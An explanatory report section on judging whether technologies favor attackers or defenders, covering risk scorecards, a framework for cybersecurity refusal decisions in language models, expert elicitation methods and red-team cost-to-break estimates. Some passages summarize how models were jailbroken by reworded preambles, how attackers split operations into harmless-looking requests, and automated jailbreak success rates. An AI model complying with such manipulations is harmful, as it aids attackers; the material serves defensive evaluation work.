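Owocki wrote his five criteria specifically for d/acc funding. "Threat model clarity" covers what the technology defends against and how severe and likely that threat is. "Defense-offense ratio" is about whether the technology mainly strengthens defense or also meaningfully helps offense, though Owocki gives no way to calculate it. A project also does better if it is open, affordable and usable by non-experts, if it makes systems more resilient (by removing single points of failure, for example), and if there is evidence that it has already worked.

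That last criterion, "retroactive evidence", is reasonable for a fund that rewards past achievements, but such evidence usually doesn't exist before deployment. A funder who scored missing evidence as zero would systematically prefer established tools to new ones, even when the new ones have much larger expected benefits. It would be better to omit the criterion for prototypes or replace it with evidence from trials.

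*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) rates single requests rather than whole technologies, to help AI companies decide which requests their models should refuse. Cybersecurity experts rate each request on five dimensions, using four or five ordered categories for each. Two dimensions concern harm (how much of an attack the response would carry out, and how bad that attack would be), and two concern defense (how much the response would improve security, and how often legitimate users make such requests). The fifth, technical complexity, affects both harm and defense.

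A decision tree then uses the ratings to allow or refuse each request. The strictest example allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. A company with a different tolerance for risk can use the same ratings with another tree.

| Scorecard | Criteria | Scale | Raters | How ratings become a verdict | Does it rate defensive gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
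| Tucker (2012) | Accessibility, ease of misuse, magnitude, imminence; then governability | Low, medium, high | Specialists in each technology | Medium or high risk leads to a governability rating, which narrows the choice of controls | No |
| National Academies (2018) | Usability of the technology, usability as a weapon, requirements of actors, potential for mitigation | Five levels of concern | Expert committee | Overall judgment of relative concern | No, only existing defenses |
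| Global Risk Index (2025) | Misuse-relevant capabilities; maturity and availability | "Very low" to "critical" for capabilities | The Index's research team | Composite score gives Red, Amber or no immediate action | No |
| Hanke and colleagues | Separate lists for risk and benefit | None yet | Institutional reviewers and funders | Composite assessment leads to proportionate safeguards | Yes |
| Corsi and colleagues | Six factors, each with two parts | None | Not specified | No rule | Yes, in discussion |
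| Owocki | Threat model clarity, defense-offense ratio, accessibility, systemic resilience, retroactive evidence | None | Not specified | No rule | Yes |
| Linder and colleagues | Offensive contribution, offensive risk, technical complexity, defensive benefit, legitimate frequency | Four or five categories each | Cybersecurity experts | Decision tree gives permission or refusal | Yes |

Most of the scorecards that rate defensive gain have no scale. The exception is the one by Linder and colleagues, who have an easier job because they rate requests rather than technologies. An expert can read a whole request in a minute and see roughly what an answer would contain, which isn't possible with a technology.

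### One tool, two verdicts

AI tools that find flaws in software are a good test case, because attackers and defenders want the same thing from them. If a nonprofit asked for money to build one and give it away, an evaluator could try both Owocki's framework and Tucker's, though Tucker intended his for biology and chemistry.

On Tucker's criteria, the tool's accessibility is high because anyone could download it. Ease of misuse is perhaps medium because someone still has to turn a flaw into a working attack, although AI can increasingly help with that. The magnitude of harm could be high if the flaw is in software that hospitals or power companies use. Imminence is high because attackers already use AI in real intrusions. The overall risk is therefore high. Governability is low because software is easy to copy, the field moves fast and developers work in many countries. By these criteria,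 the tool is a dangerous technology that little beyond voluntary measures will restrain.

On Owocki's criteria, the threat is clear and severe, but the defense-offense ratio is uncertain. Accessibility is excellent, because the tool is free and a small organization could use it. The tool contributes to resilience, since a single repair to a widely used program can protect everyone who installs the update. If similar tools have already led to repairs, there is also some retroactive evidence. The project looks like a strong candidate for a grant, unless the evaluator lets the uncertain ratio override the other criteria, and Owocki doesn't say when it should.

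The evaluator used almost the same facts on both forms. Tucker's form treats the tool's availability to anyone as a danger and its practical use as a sign of imminent misuse, while Owocki's treats the availability as a merit and the use as proof of value. The verdicts don't strictly contradict each other, because Tucker was deciding what to control and Owocki is deciding what to fund. A funder could accept both and pay for the tool on condition that the nonprofit limits who gets it.

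Neither form includes how much effort each side already makes, which determined who benefited in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, or how quickly defenders install repairs. An evaluator could therefore complete either form carefully and still be wrong about which side a technology would help.

Linder and colleagues' categories help with a different part of the problem. Their examples are requests about one private codebase. Scanning it for common flaws makes only a minimal contribution to an attack. If the user also wants working exploits for any flaws, the contribution is meaningful. If the model is then asked to search the internet for vulnerable targets and attack them, it automates nearly the whole operation. Scanning the code and proposing repairs, by contrast, is common defensive work.

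So "an AI tool that finds vulnerabilities" is too broad a label to score. The nonprofit could build a version that finds flaws and drafts repairs but doesn't write exploits, and this version would probably score better on both forms. It would not be a complete solution, because a skilled attacker can write the exploit and some defenders need one to prove that a flaw is serious. Attackers can also split an operation into many small, harmless-looking requests. Linder and colleagues cite a real intrusion, GTG-1002, as an example, and say that rating individual requests must be combined with monitoring across requests.

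Linder and colleagues rate the technical content of a request and ignore the user's stated purpose, because in one test three leading AI models refused a request and then complied with the same request when it had a different preamble. Funders face a similar problem, since everyone who applies to a defensive fund will describe their purpose as defensive. The rating should therefore depend on what the finished tool would do in someone else's hands.

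### Accessible to whom?

Accessibility is how easily a given group can obtain and use a technology. It needs at least two ratings, one for defenders and one for attackers, because wider access can help either group. Corsi and colleagues say in their general description that restricting access limits defensive applications as well as misuse, but the access level entry in their disinformation example mentions only malicious users. Hanke and colleagues raise a model's risk score when its developers plan to release it more openly, but their list of benefit factors doesn't include how many defenders could use it. Owocki gives credit for broad access without subtracting anything for the attackers who also get it.

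A single rating would do little harm if access for both groups always rose and fell together. Often it doesn't. Carter and Butchello point out that an open model is not necessarily an accessible one, because people need computing power and technical skill to run it. Suppose the nonprofit can either publish its flaw-finder in full or offer it as a free web service that checks who its users are. The numbers here are invented:

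| Release plan | Criminal gangs able to use it, out of 50 | Hospitals able to use it, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 45 | 100 |
| Free web service with identity checks | 10 | 600 |

A rater scoring accessibility as a single criterion would probably give the published version the higher mark, because it is open to everyone. If the scorecard uses two accessibility criteria instead, the web service does better on both. The gangs have programmers and the hospitals mostly don't, so removing technical obstacles helps the hospitals more. The operator of a monitored service can also notice suspicious use and cut off the user, which is impossible once somebody has downloaded the model.

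The comparison could go the other way. A hospital may be unwilling to upload confidential code to somebody else's server, and a security researcher may need the full model to adapt it. Identity checks can also exclude people who should have access. Several experts whom Carter and Butchello consulted worried that such checks favor well-known institutions over newer or poorer ones, especially in the Global South. And a web service gives its operator power over everyone who depends on it, which is a drawback by Buterin's standards even if the operator behaves well. The separate ratings won't settle these disputes, but they show what people disagree about.

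Linder and colleagues use their rating of technical complexity on both sides of the comparison. An expert-level answer gives more help to unskilled attackers and unskilled defenders alike. How much each side gains depends on how skilled it already was. A tool that makes expert work easy should favor defense if attackers were already experts and most defenders were not, and offense if lack of skill was what mainly held attackers back. Ransomware gangs may be closer to the first case and would-be bioterrorists to the second. A funder therefore can't reuse an accessibility rating from cybersecurity in biology, even for similar kinds of AI.

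### Criticism and replies

The Global Risk Index has attracted criticism partly because it produced definite results. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, note that it does not name the tools it scored, and they interpret this as a deliberate precaution. A public list of Red tools would help anyone planning an attack choose which ones to use. But without the names, outside biologists can't check whether a particular tool deserved its color. An index of defensive projects would need less secrecy, at least about which projects scored well.

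A score can also go out of date quickly. Zakaria reports that most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND acknowledges that existing assessments are mostly static and descriptive, and is responding with a Risk Index Observatory that will track new tools. Automated searches and a language model would do the first screening, and experts would review the flagged tools. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to assess their own models, though it stresses that a good result won't be a safety certificate.

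It is not yet known whether the Index's method works before deployment. Its creators recommended that funders apply the rubrics before paying for a tool. Hanke and colleagues object that the rubrics were meant for finished tools and that nobody has yet explored how well they work at earlier stages. Nobody has yet explored this for their own proposal either, and they call for trials on real projects and simulated reviews of past ones.

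Hanke and colleagues also acknowledge that raters can be unreliable. A researcher who flags a risky model may lose time or funding, a company may put its commercial interests first, and a funder may lack the expertise to judge the risk. Even disinterested experts can interpret a phrase like "reasonably anticipated" differently. Hanke and colleagues suggest worked examples for each rating, at least two independent reviewers, and an anonymized record of past decisions so that others can measure how often reviewers agree.

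Linder and colleagues' experts disagreed only slightly about how much of an attack a response would carry out, but they disagreed more about the skill required. Some thought that extracting data from a Windows file called NTDS.dit took one to three years of experience, and others thought it took three to ten. Ratings of how often legitimate users make a request were highly subjective, because each expert was thinking of the organizations where he or she had worked. For that dimension, Linder and colleagues would prefer collected data to expert opinion.

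## How are experts asked whether a technology favors attackers or defenders?

There are few records of how an undeployed technology performs, so the ratings on a scorecard depend largely on expert judgment. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining, checking and combining experts' numerical judgments. It differs from an ordinary committee meeting mainly in that experts commit to numbers before they hear one another, and then again afterwards.

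### Wording the question

Several surveys have asked whether AI favors defense, in almost those words. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked AI and security experts to rate the balance from 0 (only attackers benefit from AI) to 100 (only defenders do). The mean answer was 34.2 for two years ahead, 43.6 for five years and 49.8 for ten. The ten-year answers had a standard deviation of 26 points, so many respondents expected a clear advantage for one side or the other, even though the mean was close to parity. Even for the next two years, about 29 percent expected defenders to gain more.

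Potter and colleagues describe the two-year result as a balance that favors attackers by 31.7 percent. It is unclear what that is a percentage of. It doesn't mean 31.7 percent more attacks or money lost, and no later event could show that 34 was a more accurate answer than 45.

The answer to a vague question also depends more on how it is framed. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 111 national security professionals answered a survey between April and July 2026. Asked about defense alone, 81 percent thought all defensive cyber capabilities were very likely to improve, but when asked about the balance between attack and defense, 57 percent expected AI to tilt it toward attackers. Both can be true, since attackers may improve faster, but either result alone would be misleading.

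A better question describes an event that an outsider could count, gives a date, and comes in two versions, one with the technology and one without. For the nonprofit's flaw-finding tool, the organizer might ask, "Of the 1,000 hospitals on this list, how many will cancel operations during 2027 because of ransomware if all of them get the tool by January 1? How many if none do?" If an expert answers 30 and 40, the estimated benefit is 10 fewer disrupted hospitals. The organizer can also ask for the least a gang would have to spend to shut down one of these hospitals, with and without the tool. Both versions of a question should state the baseline, including which commercial tools the hospitals could buy anyway, so that experts don't each imagine a different one.

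The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, comes close to this form. It asked experts to forecast the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and $70 billion if it is rapid. Money lost is a good measure because it reflects the efforts of both attackers and defenders. But rapid AI progress would change many things at once, so the $24 billion gap doesn't show the effect of any particular tool.

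A good forecasting question needs more than a deadline. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) collected forecasts from 67 people on whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before July 1, 2026. To judge the outcome, somebody has to decide what counts as significant and whose attribution to accept. The question also has no second version for comparison, so even a perfect forecast would only describe the threat and wouldn't help anyone choose a defense.

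### From private estimates to a group estimate

The organizer needs a panel that understands both attack and defense. For the hospital question, the panel should include people who break into networks for a living, such as penetration testers, and people who defend them. A panel of only defenders might miss an easy way around the tool, and one without them might not know how rarely a hospital can take its systems offline to install a fix.

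The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is the oldest of the standard procedures. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymized feedback and controlled interaction. Each expert first answers privately. The organizer then sends everyone a summary of the answers, without names so that it is easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The experts answer again, and the rounds continue until they converge or it becomes clear that they won't.

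*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) presents a study by Campbell as a model, in which 20 security practitioners agreed on countermeasures against social engineering (attacks that trick people rather than machines) after three rounds. It advises organizers to report who counted as an expert, how many people dropped out between rounds, what rule ended the process and what statistic defined consensus. It also warns that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". People may converge because they heard a good argument or are tired of being the outlier.

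The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi method that includes direct discussion among the experts. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, experts first estimate alone, then discuss the results together and revise their estimates. The organizer combines only the revised estimates. For each quantity, an expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies between the two extremes. This four-part format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

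Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps a criminal group attack small companies with ransomware. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Their model multiplies four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

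The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities for the separate steps of an attack, such as getting in and spreading through the network. The experts estimated each factor assuming that AI could solve a specific hacking problem from a standard test, then again for harder problems. Superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) led the discussion between the two rounds. To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew all the factors from that person's stated ranges. This gave every expert equal weight and preserved their disagreements in the final distribution.

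A full model for one scenario can require 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and the process takes weeks or months. Murray and colleagues' panel estimated only how AI would help attackers, so a funder would need another set of estimates for the same attack against a defender who also has AI.

### Weighting experts by their record

Delphi and IDEA usually weight all panelists equally, while Cooke's classical model gives more weight to those who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, experts answer the target questions and calibration questions from their field, whose true answers are known or will be soon. In the common version, an expert gives three values for each question: a median, a low value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

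Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the two scores that the organizer calculates from these answers. The calibration score is high if the true values fall inside and outside the expert's ranges about as often as they should. The information score is high if the ranges are narrow. An expert's weight is the product:

weight = calibration score × information score

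The organizer then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and may give zero to anyone whose calibration is very poor.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions about past attacks on hospitals. Two of the true values fall outside Ana's ranges, one on each side. Ben's ranges are narrower, and four true values fall outside them, two on each side. The remaining values are evenly split around the medians. Each range should miss one time in ten, so Ana did slightly worse than expected and Ben did much worse. A standard statistical test gives them calibration scores of about 0.83 and 0.10. If their information scores are 1 and 2, multiplying the two scores gives 0.83 for Ana and 0.20 for Ben, so Ana gets about 80 percent of the weight. If Ana expects 40 disrupted hospitals next year and Ben expects 90, the combined mean is 50, compared with 65 under equal weights.

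| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous feedback over several rounds | Open discussion between two rounds | Not required |
| Typical answer | A rating or an estimate | Lowest, highest, best guess, confidence | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles |
| Combination | A statistic of the last round, such as the median | Usually an equal-weight average of the revised estimates | An average weighted by calibration and information |
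| Main difficulty with a new technology | Agreement may be mere conformity | A persuasive speaker can mislead everyone | Good calibration questions are hard to find |

The evidence for weighting experts by performance is fairly good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that performance-weighted combinations improved predictions by 43 percent over a simpler method, compared with 29 percent for equally weighted ones. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015. However, that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, and the weights do less well on questions held back for testing.

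For technologies that haven't been built, the main difficulty is choosing the calibration questions. An expert who knows how long hospitals took to install last year's patches, and is suitably unsure about what they don't know, deserves some trust, but may still be unable to predict how gangs will respond to a tool that is new to them. Hemming, working in ecology, shows how to combine the methods by adding Cooke's weights to IDEA's four-part questions.

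### A ranking of AI crimes, seven years later

At a two-day workshop in February 2019, 31 people ranked crimes that AI might make possible over the next fifteen years. The Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London helped organize the workshop. Fourteen participants came from universities, ten from the public sector (including police and defense) and seven from companies.

Small mixed groups rated the crimes on harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. For each dimension they placed sticky notes on a grid of seven columns, which had room for four crimes in the middle column and only one at each end. The grid stopped people from calling everything severe, but it also meant that a rating showed only how a crime compared with the others. The organizers averaged the groups' ratings, put the four dimensions on a common scale and took the lower of two sums:

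threat = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

A crime therefore ranked high only if it was likely to succeed and also either rewarding or damaging. Audio and video impersonation ranked first. The others in the top group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

Crime data support the delegates' first choice, impersonation, but don't confirm the order of the whole list. Potter and colleagues describe a Hong Kong case in which criminals used deepfakes to impersonate a chief financial officer on a video call and stole $25 million. Among attacks on people, their respondents rated impersonation as the one AI helps most, at 4.5 out of 5. Losses reported to the FBI also doubled between 2022 and 2025, although that total covers all cyber-enabled crime and doesn't show AI's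 share. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that AI-enabled scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common they are remain limited.

Other rankings look worse. Delegates put cyberattacks that use machine learning to probe many systems at once in the middle group, partly because they were unsure that criminals could carry them out, but attackers have since used AI in real intrusions. The list also had no separate entry for fake sexual images of real people, which Bengio and colleagues include among the harms already occurring. The fear that driverless vehicles will be used as weapons is still untested, and the fifteen-year period runs until 2034.

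Like most of the biosecurity scorecards, the list ranks dangers rather than defenses. The formula ranks a crime higher if it is harder to defeat, but a funder may prefer to work on crimes that are very harmful and fairly easy to stop. Driverless vehicles were an example, since delegates expected ordinary barriers to work against them. The workshop's organizers recognized this problem and suggested comparing harm with difficulty of defeat when deciding where to spend money.

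### Putting a number on safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, is closer to what a defensive funder needs. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled generalist forecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The respondents then revised their estimates supposing that AI had each of thirteen possible capabilities, and again supposing that some of those capabilities were combined with safeguards.

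| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the package of safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models closed and protect them against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and the law would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, the package lowers the probability by 0.85 percentage points. Multiplied by 100,000 deaths, that reduction would save at least 850 lives a year in expectation.

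This is a rare with-and-without estimate of a defense, but it is too coarse to rank projects. The 0.85 points are for the whole package, so a funder can't use them to choose between DNA screening and work on jailbreaks. The figure is also a difference between two medians, which may not match the difference a typical expert had in mind. It also seems odd that a world where half of non-experts can make influenza would be slightly safer than one where AI does well on a test, and differences that small are probably noise.

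### How far to trust the answers

Most participants in that study expected AI to match the top virologists after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

In another case, experts erred in the opposite direction. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the AI models of summer 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

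| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But with only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and one trial is weak evidence for preferring forecasters to specialists. It also provides little evidence about today's models. Still, a funder can't correct expert estimates with a simple discount, because the experts underrated AI's performance on a test, as the missed date for o3 showed, and overrated its practical help to novices in this trial.

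Experts also disagree widely. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. If a new air filter would prevent a tenth of such outbreaks, estimates of its benefit would also vary 200-fold. The range narrowed greatly after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. That is encouraging because they were responding partly to real evidence, but a narrower range can still exclude the true probability.

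Murray and colleagues checked whether experts knew when to be unsure. If everyone has the same information, a person whose best guess is far from the group's should give a wider range. The correlation between distance from the group's guess and width of the range averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 for individual experts. The experts' estimates of attacker numbers and amounts of money also varied much more than their probabilities did. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. When a question compares outcomes with and without a technology, this kind of mistake can reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

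On rare, distant events, calibration is nearly impossible to check. At 0.3 percent a year, there is a 14 percent chance of at least one epidemic in fifty years, and at 1.5 percent a year there is a 53 percent chance. Fifty years without an epidemic would be only weak evidence between the two. Specialists and superforecasters can therefore go on disagreeing. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that in a 2022 tournament superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did, except for natural pathogens. Nobody yet knows which group was closer. (The record of older technology forecasts is a separate matter.)

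### When the best-informed people can't explain

An intelligence officer may know how a gang would get around a new tool but be unable to tell the panel. This harms the discussion stage most, because the officer can give a number but can't explain it. At the 2019 workshop, delegates called their ratings of military robots speculative because armed forces keep such capabilities secret.

Organizers also withhold some information. Williams notes that organizers of the 2022 tournament asked one biological question in a separate one-off survey rather than in the main rounds, because they feared that discussing it would spread dangerous information. The Institute for Security and Technology kept all responses confidential and published only totals and a few unattributed quotes. Confidentiality probably makes officials more candid, but it prevents outsiders from examining their reasoning. Cooke's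 calibration questions could help, because they let a panel judge experts by their record even when the experts don't share their reasoning.

Murray and colleagues also tried simulated experts, which are cheap and easy to question. They gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional personas and compared its estimates with those of the human panel. Its probability estimates were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities and sums of money were sometimes 70 percent lower, and its estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the humans'. The personas also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Because the true answers are unknown, neither the lower estimates nor the closer agreement shows that the model was better.

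### The case for asking anyway

*Expert Elicitation* observes that people turn to experts when data and models can't provide the answer, which also makes the experts' answers hard to validate. This is true of the offense-defense balance. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes AI's possible effects on that balance as both significant and difficult to measure. A funder who refuses to use uncertain estimates still has to choose a project, and will be relying on someone's guess without a written range or a stated reason.

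Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. They argue that publishing the numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. If half of a panel expects the hospital tool to work and half doesn't, the estimates may show that they agree about the gangs and disagree only about how quickly hospitals install repairs. The funder can check that in a few dozen hospitals before paying for a thousand.

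## What can red teams' cost-to-break estimates show?

A funder can hire a red team to estimate how much a gang would have to spend to shut down a hospital, instead of asking experts. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find out how well the defenses work. If the team records what it spends, the funder can estimate the cost to break, which is the least money, time or skill an attacker needs to defeat a given defense.

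### Where the measure came from

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed the cost to break as a way for software companies to compete on security. Customers couldn't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so companies copied one another's security features and all claimed to be the safest. Cryptographers already judged a code by what it would cost to break with the cheapest equipment and the best known techniques. Schechter wanted a similar figure for whole programs, and thought companies could get it by offering rewards to anyone who found a flaw.

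Researchers working for the US military were already measuring attackers' effort directly. At the NSPW 2000 security workshop, Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood presented the "adversary work factor". They hypothesized that the effort an adversary needs can be measured and shows where complex information systems are strong or weak. A Bellevue University page on security management compares the work factor to the ratings on safes, which give the time a safe must withstand a burglary attempt. *Lessons learned in using live red teams in IA experiments* (2003) draws on more than a dozen laboratory experiments that programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had run since April 1999.

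The comparison with safes is limited because every burglar has to drill through the steel again. Once somebody has found a flaw in a piece of software, a second attack may cost almost nothing.

### When does a higher cost deter?

A thief motivated by money won't attack if the attack costs more than it brings in. In Schechter's example, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 should be strong enough to protect $100. He adds in a footnote that this holds only if the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

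With widely used software, the thief usually can. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, calculate what an unreported flaw is worth to someone who uses it on one victim after another until the defenders discover and patch it:

value of the flaw = (chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × penalty) / chance of discovery

Suppose each attempted theft from a hospital has an 80 percent chance of yielding $50,000 and a 1 percent chance of a conviction that would cost the thief $500,000. The expected profit per attempt is $35,000. If each attempt also has a 10 percent chance of exposing the flaw, the flaw is worth $350,000 to the thief. A hospital with only $50,000 to lose can therefore still be a target when its software costs $100,000 to break, because the thief can use the same flaw on other hospitals.

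If hospitals share information about attacks and double the chance of discovery, the flaw's value falls by half, to $175,000, but the cost to break stays the same. A funder who ranked projects only by how much they raise that cost would give information sharing a score of zero.

Schechter and Smith limit their model to thieves who won't knowingly lose money, and contrast them with terrorists. A high cost to break can still stop a terrorist, but only if it exceeds what he can afford, so the funder has to compare it with his budget instead of his profit.

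### Upper and lower bounds

The lowest cost at which anyone has broken a system is an upper bound on the minimum cost of breaking it. If a red team breaks it for $10,000, a cleverer attacker might do it for $2,000.

A lower bound on the cost to break a technology is harder to get. Schechter's method is to offer a reward for every flaw, fix each one, and continue until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would presumably have done so. The security company RSA offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its keys, and Schechter thinks the unclaimed money may have helped make its system an industry standard. The method works only if enough capable people know about the offer and would rather sell to the company than to a criminal. Hardly anyone outside the project knows that an unreleased prototype exists. A single red team that gives up after spending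 $50,000 is much weaker evidence of a lower bound than a public reward of $50,000 that has gone unclaimed for years.

Rankings depend on how much a defense raises an attacker's costs, and the difference between two upper bounds doesn't bound the true difference. Suppose a team breaks into a hospital's network for $10,000 without a new tool and for $100,000 with it. The tool seems to add $90,000 to the attacker's costs. But if the best attackers could have broken in for $8,000 without the tool and $9,000 with it, the tool adds only $1,000, even though both of the team's figures were valid upper bounds. The estimate can also be too low if the team overlooked a cheap way into the unprotected network.

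For the estimate to be useful, the break also has to be real. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) sent 225 automatically generated attacks to each of two AI models, trying to get harmful instructions out of them. Another AI model judged the replies and counted 40 percent of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but when one of the researchers read those replies, none contained anything an attacker could act on. Many were refusals written in the requested format. For GPT-4o, the judged rate was 61 percent and the verified rate was 46 percent.

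If the attacks on Claude had cost $900, the judge's count would imply a cost of $10 per break, although the manual review found no breaks. That zero is not exact, because one person made the manual judgments and automated graders using a published scale put Claude's rate at between 2 and 12 percent. GPT-4o did much worse under all of these graders. An evaluator who relied on the original judge would have seen a modest difference between the two models and probably called both unsafe.

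### What a defense adds and what AI can take away

For a given defense, the natural measure is how much attacker cost each dollar of defense buys:

added cost per dollar = (cost to break with the defense − cost to break without it) / cost of the defense

Suppose a defense costs a hospital $30,000 and raises the cost to break from $10,000 to $100,000, and AI then cuts the cost of every attack by 90%.

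| | Cost to break without the defense | Cost to break with it | Added cost per dollar | Attacks it deters, by value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10,000 | $100,000 | $3.00 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| After AI | $1,000 | $10,000 | $0.30 | $1,000 to $10,000 |

With the defense, a hospital from which a gang could extort $50,000 was safe before AI but no longer is. Breaking into it now costs $10,000, as it did before the hospital bought the defense. Without the defense, it would now cost only $1,000. Gangs used to ignore small clinics worth $5,000 to them, but those clinics now need the defense to stay safe. Whether the defense has become more or less valuable overall depends on how many clinics and hospitals there are and how much each would lose.

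A uniform tenfold cut is also a simplification. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AI's main danger in this field is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They reviewed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, which they compare to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. For each kind, they used incident data and experts' relative cost estimates to find the stages that are hardest for attackers. They then tested an AI model on the skills those stages require. They plan to combine the results into a "cost differential score" for each model, which would be higher the more the model could cut attackers' costs.

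The same reasoning helps rank defenses. Suppose getting past a defense costs $100,000, with $80,000 going to expert programming and $20,000 to work that somebody has to do in person. If AI cuts only the programming cost tenfold, the total falls to $28,000, rather than the $10,000 it would be if both costs fell tenfold. A defense will keep more of its value if it forces attackers to do things AI can't make cheaper, and a funder can ask whether it does so before it is built.

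The published results are less complete than the plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 test challenges, including 40 percent of those about avoiding detection and 6 percent of those about exploiting flaws. The group presents these solve rates and a heat map of possible cost reductions, but a defender can't tell from a 40 percent solve rate whether an attack stage has become 10 percent or 90 percent cheaper. The tests also measured a model that others soon surpassed. Riegler and colleagues report that an Anthropic model previewed in April 2026 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts.

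Cheaper attacks also mean more attacks. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives some reason to think that defenders can keep up. If each attack has to get through n layers of defense, each layer fails with probability p, and there are N attacks, then

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With ten defensive layers that each fail 43 percent of the time, five attacks have about a 0.1 percent chance of causing a breach. Fifty attacks raise the chance to about 1 percent, and three more layers bring it back below 0.1 percent. So adding 30 percent more layers is enough to offset a tenfold increase in attacks.

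This depends on the layers failing independently, which they won't if one stolen password opens several of them. Lohn also considers attackers who learn from each failure, so that a layer stays broken once they have beaten it. Even then, 15 layers would have a better than 95 percent chance of holding off 100,000 attackers if each layer takes about 20 attempts to beat, defenders detect 5 percent of attempts, and they repair everything whenever they catch someone. Those conditions would be hard for a regional hospital to meet, and Lohn notes that extra layers can annoy users and slow their work.

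### Putting prices on both sides

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring attack and defense on the same targets. The team selected 40 flaws in 25 real software systems, whose owners had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for the flaws. Eight AI agents (AI models equipped to take actions on a computer) got up to three attempts at each of three tasks: finding a flaw without hints, exploiting a flaw the team had described, and patching a flaw the team had described. A patch counted if it stopped the team's own exploit and the program still passed its tests.

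The best agent at finding flaws earned the equivalent of $3,720 in rewards, and the best at patching earned $14,422. There is no dollar value for the exploits because the harm from an attack is harder to quantify. The dollar figures therefore measure what defenders would pay for the agents' help, but not victims' losses if the agents were used to attack them.

The study does report what the agents spent on AI for each type of task. Dividing that spending by the success rate gives the relative cost of one success. These costs give a rough offense-defense balance, where a value above 1 again favors defense.

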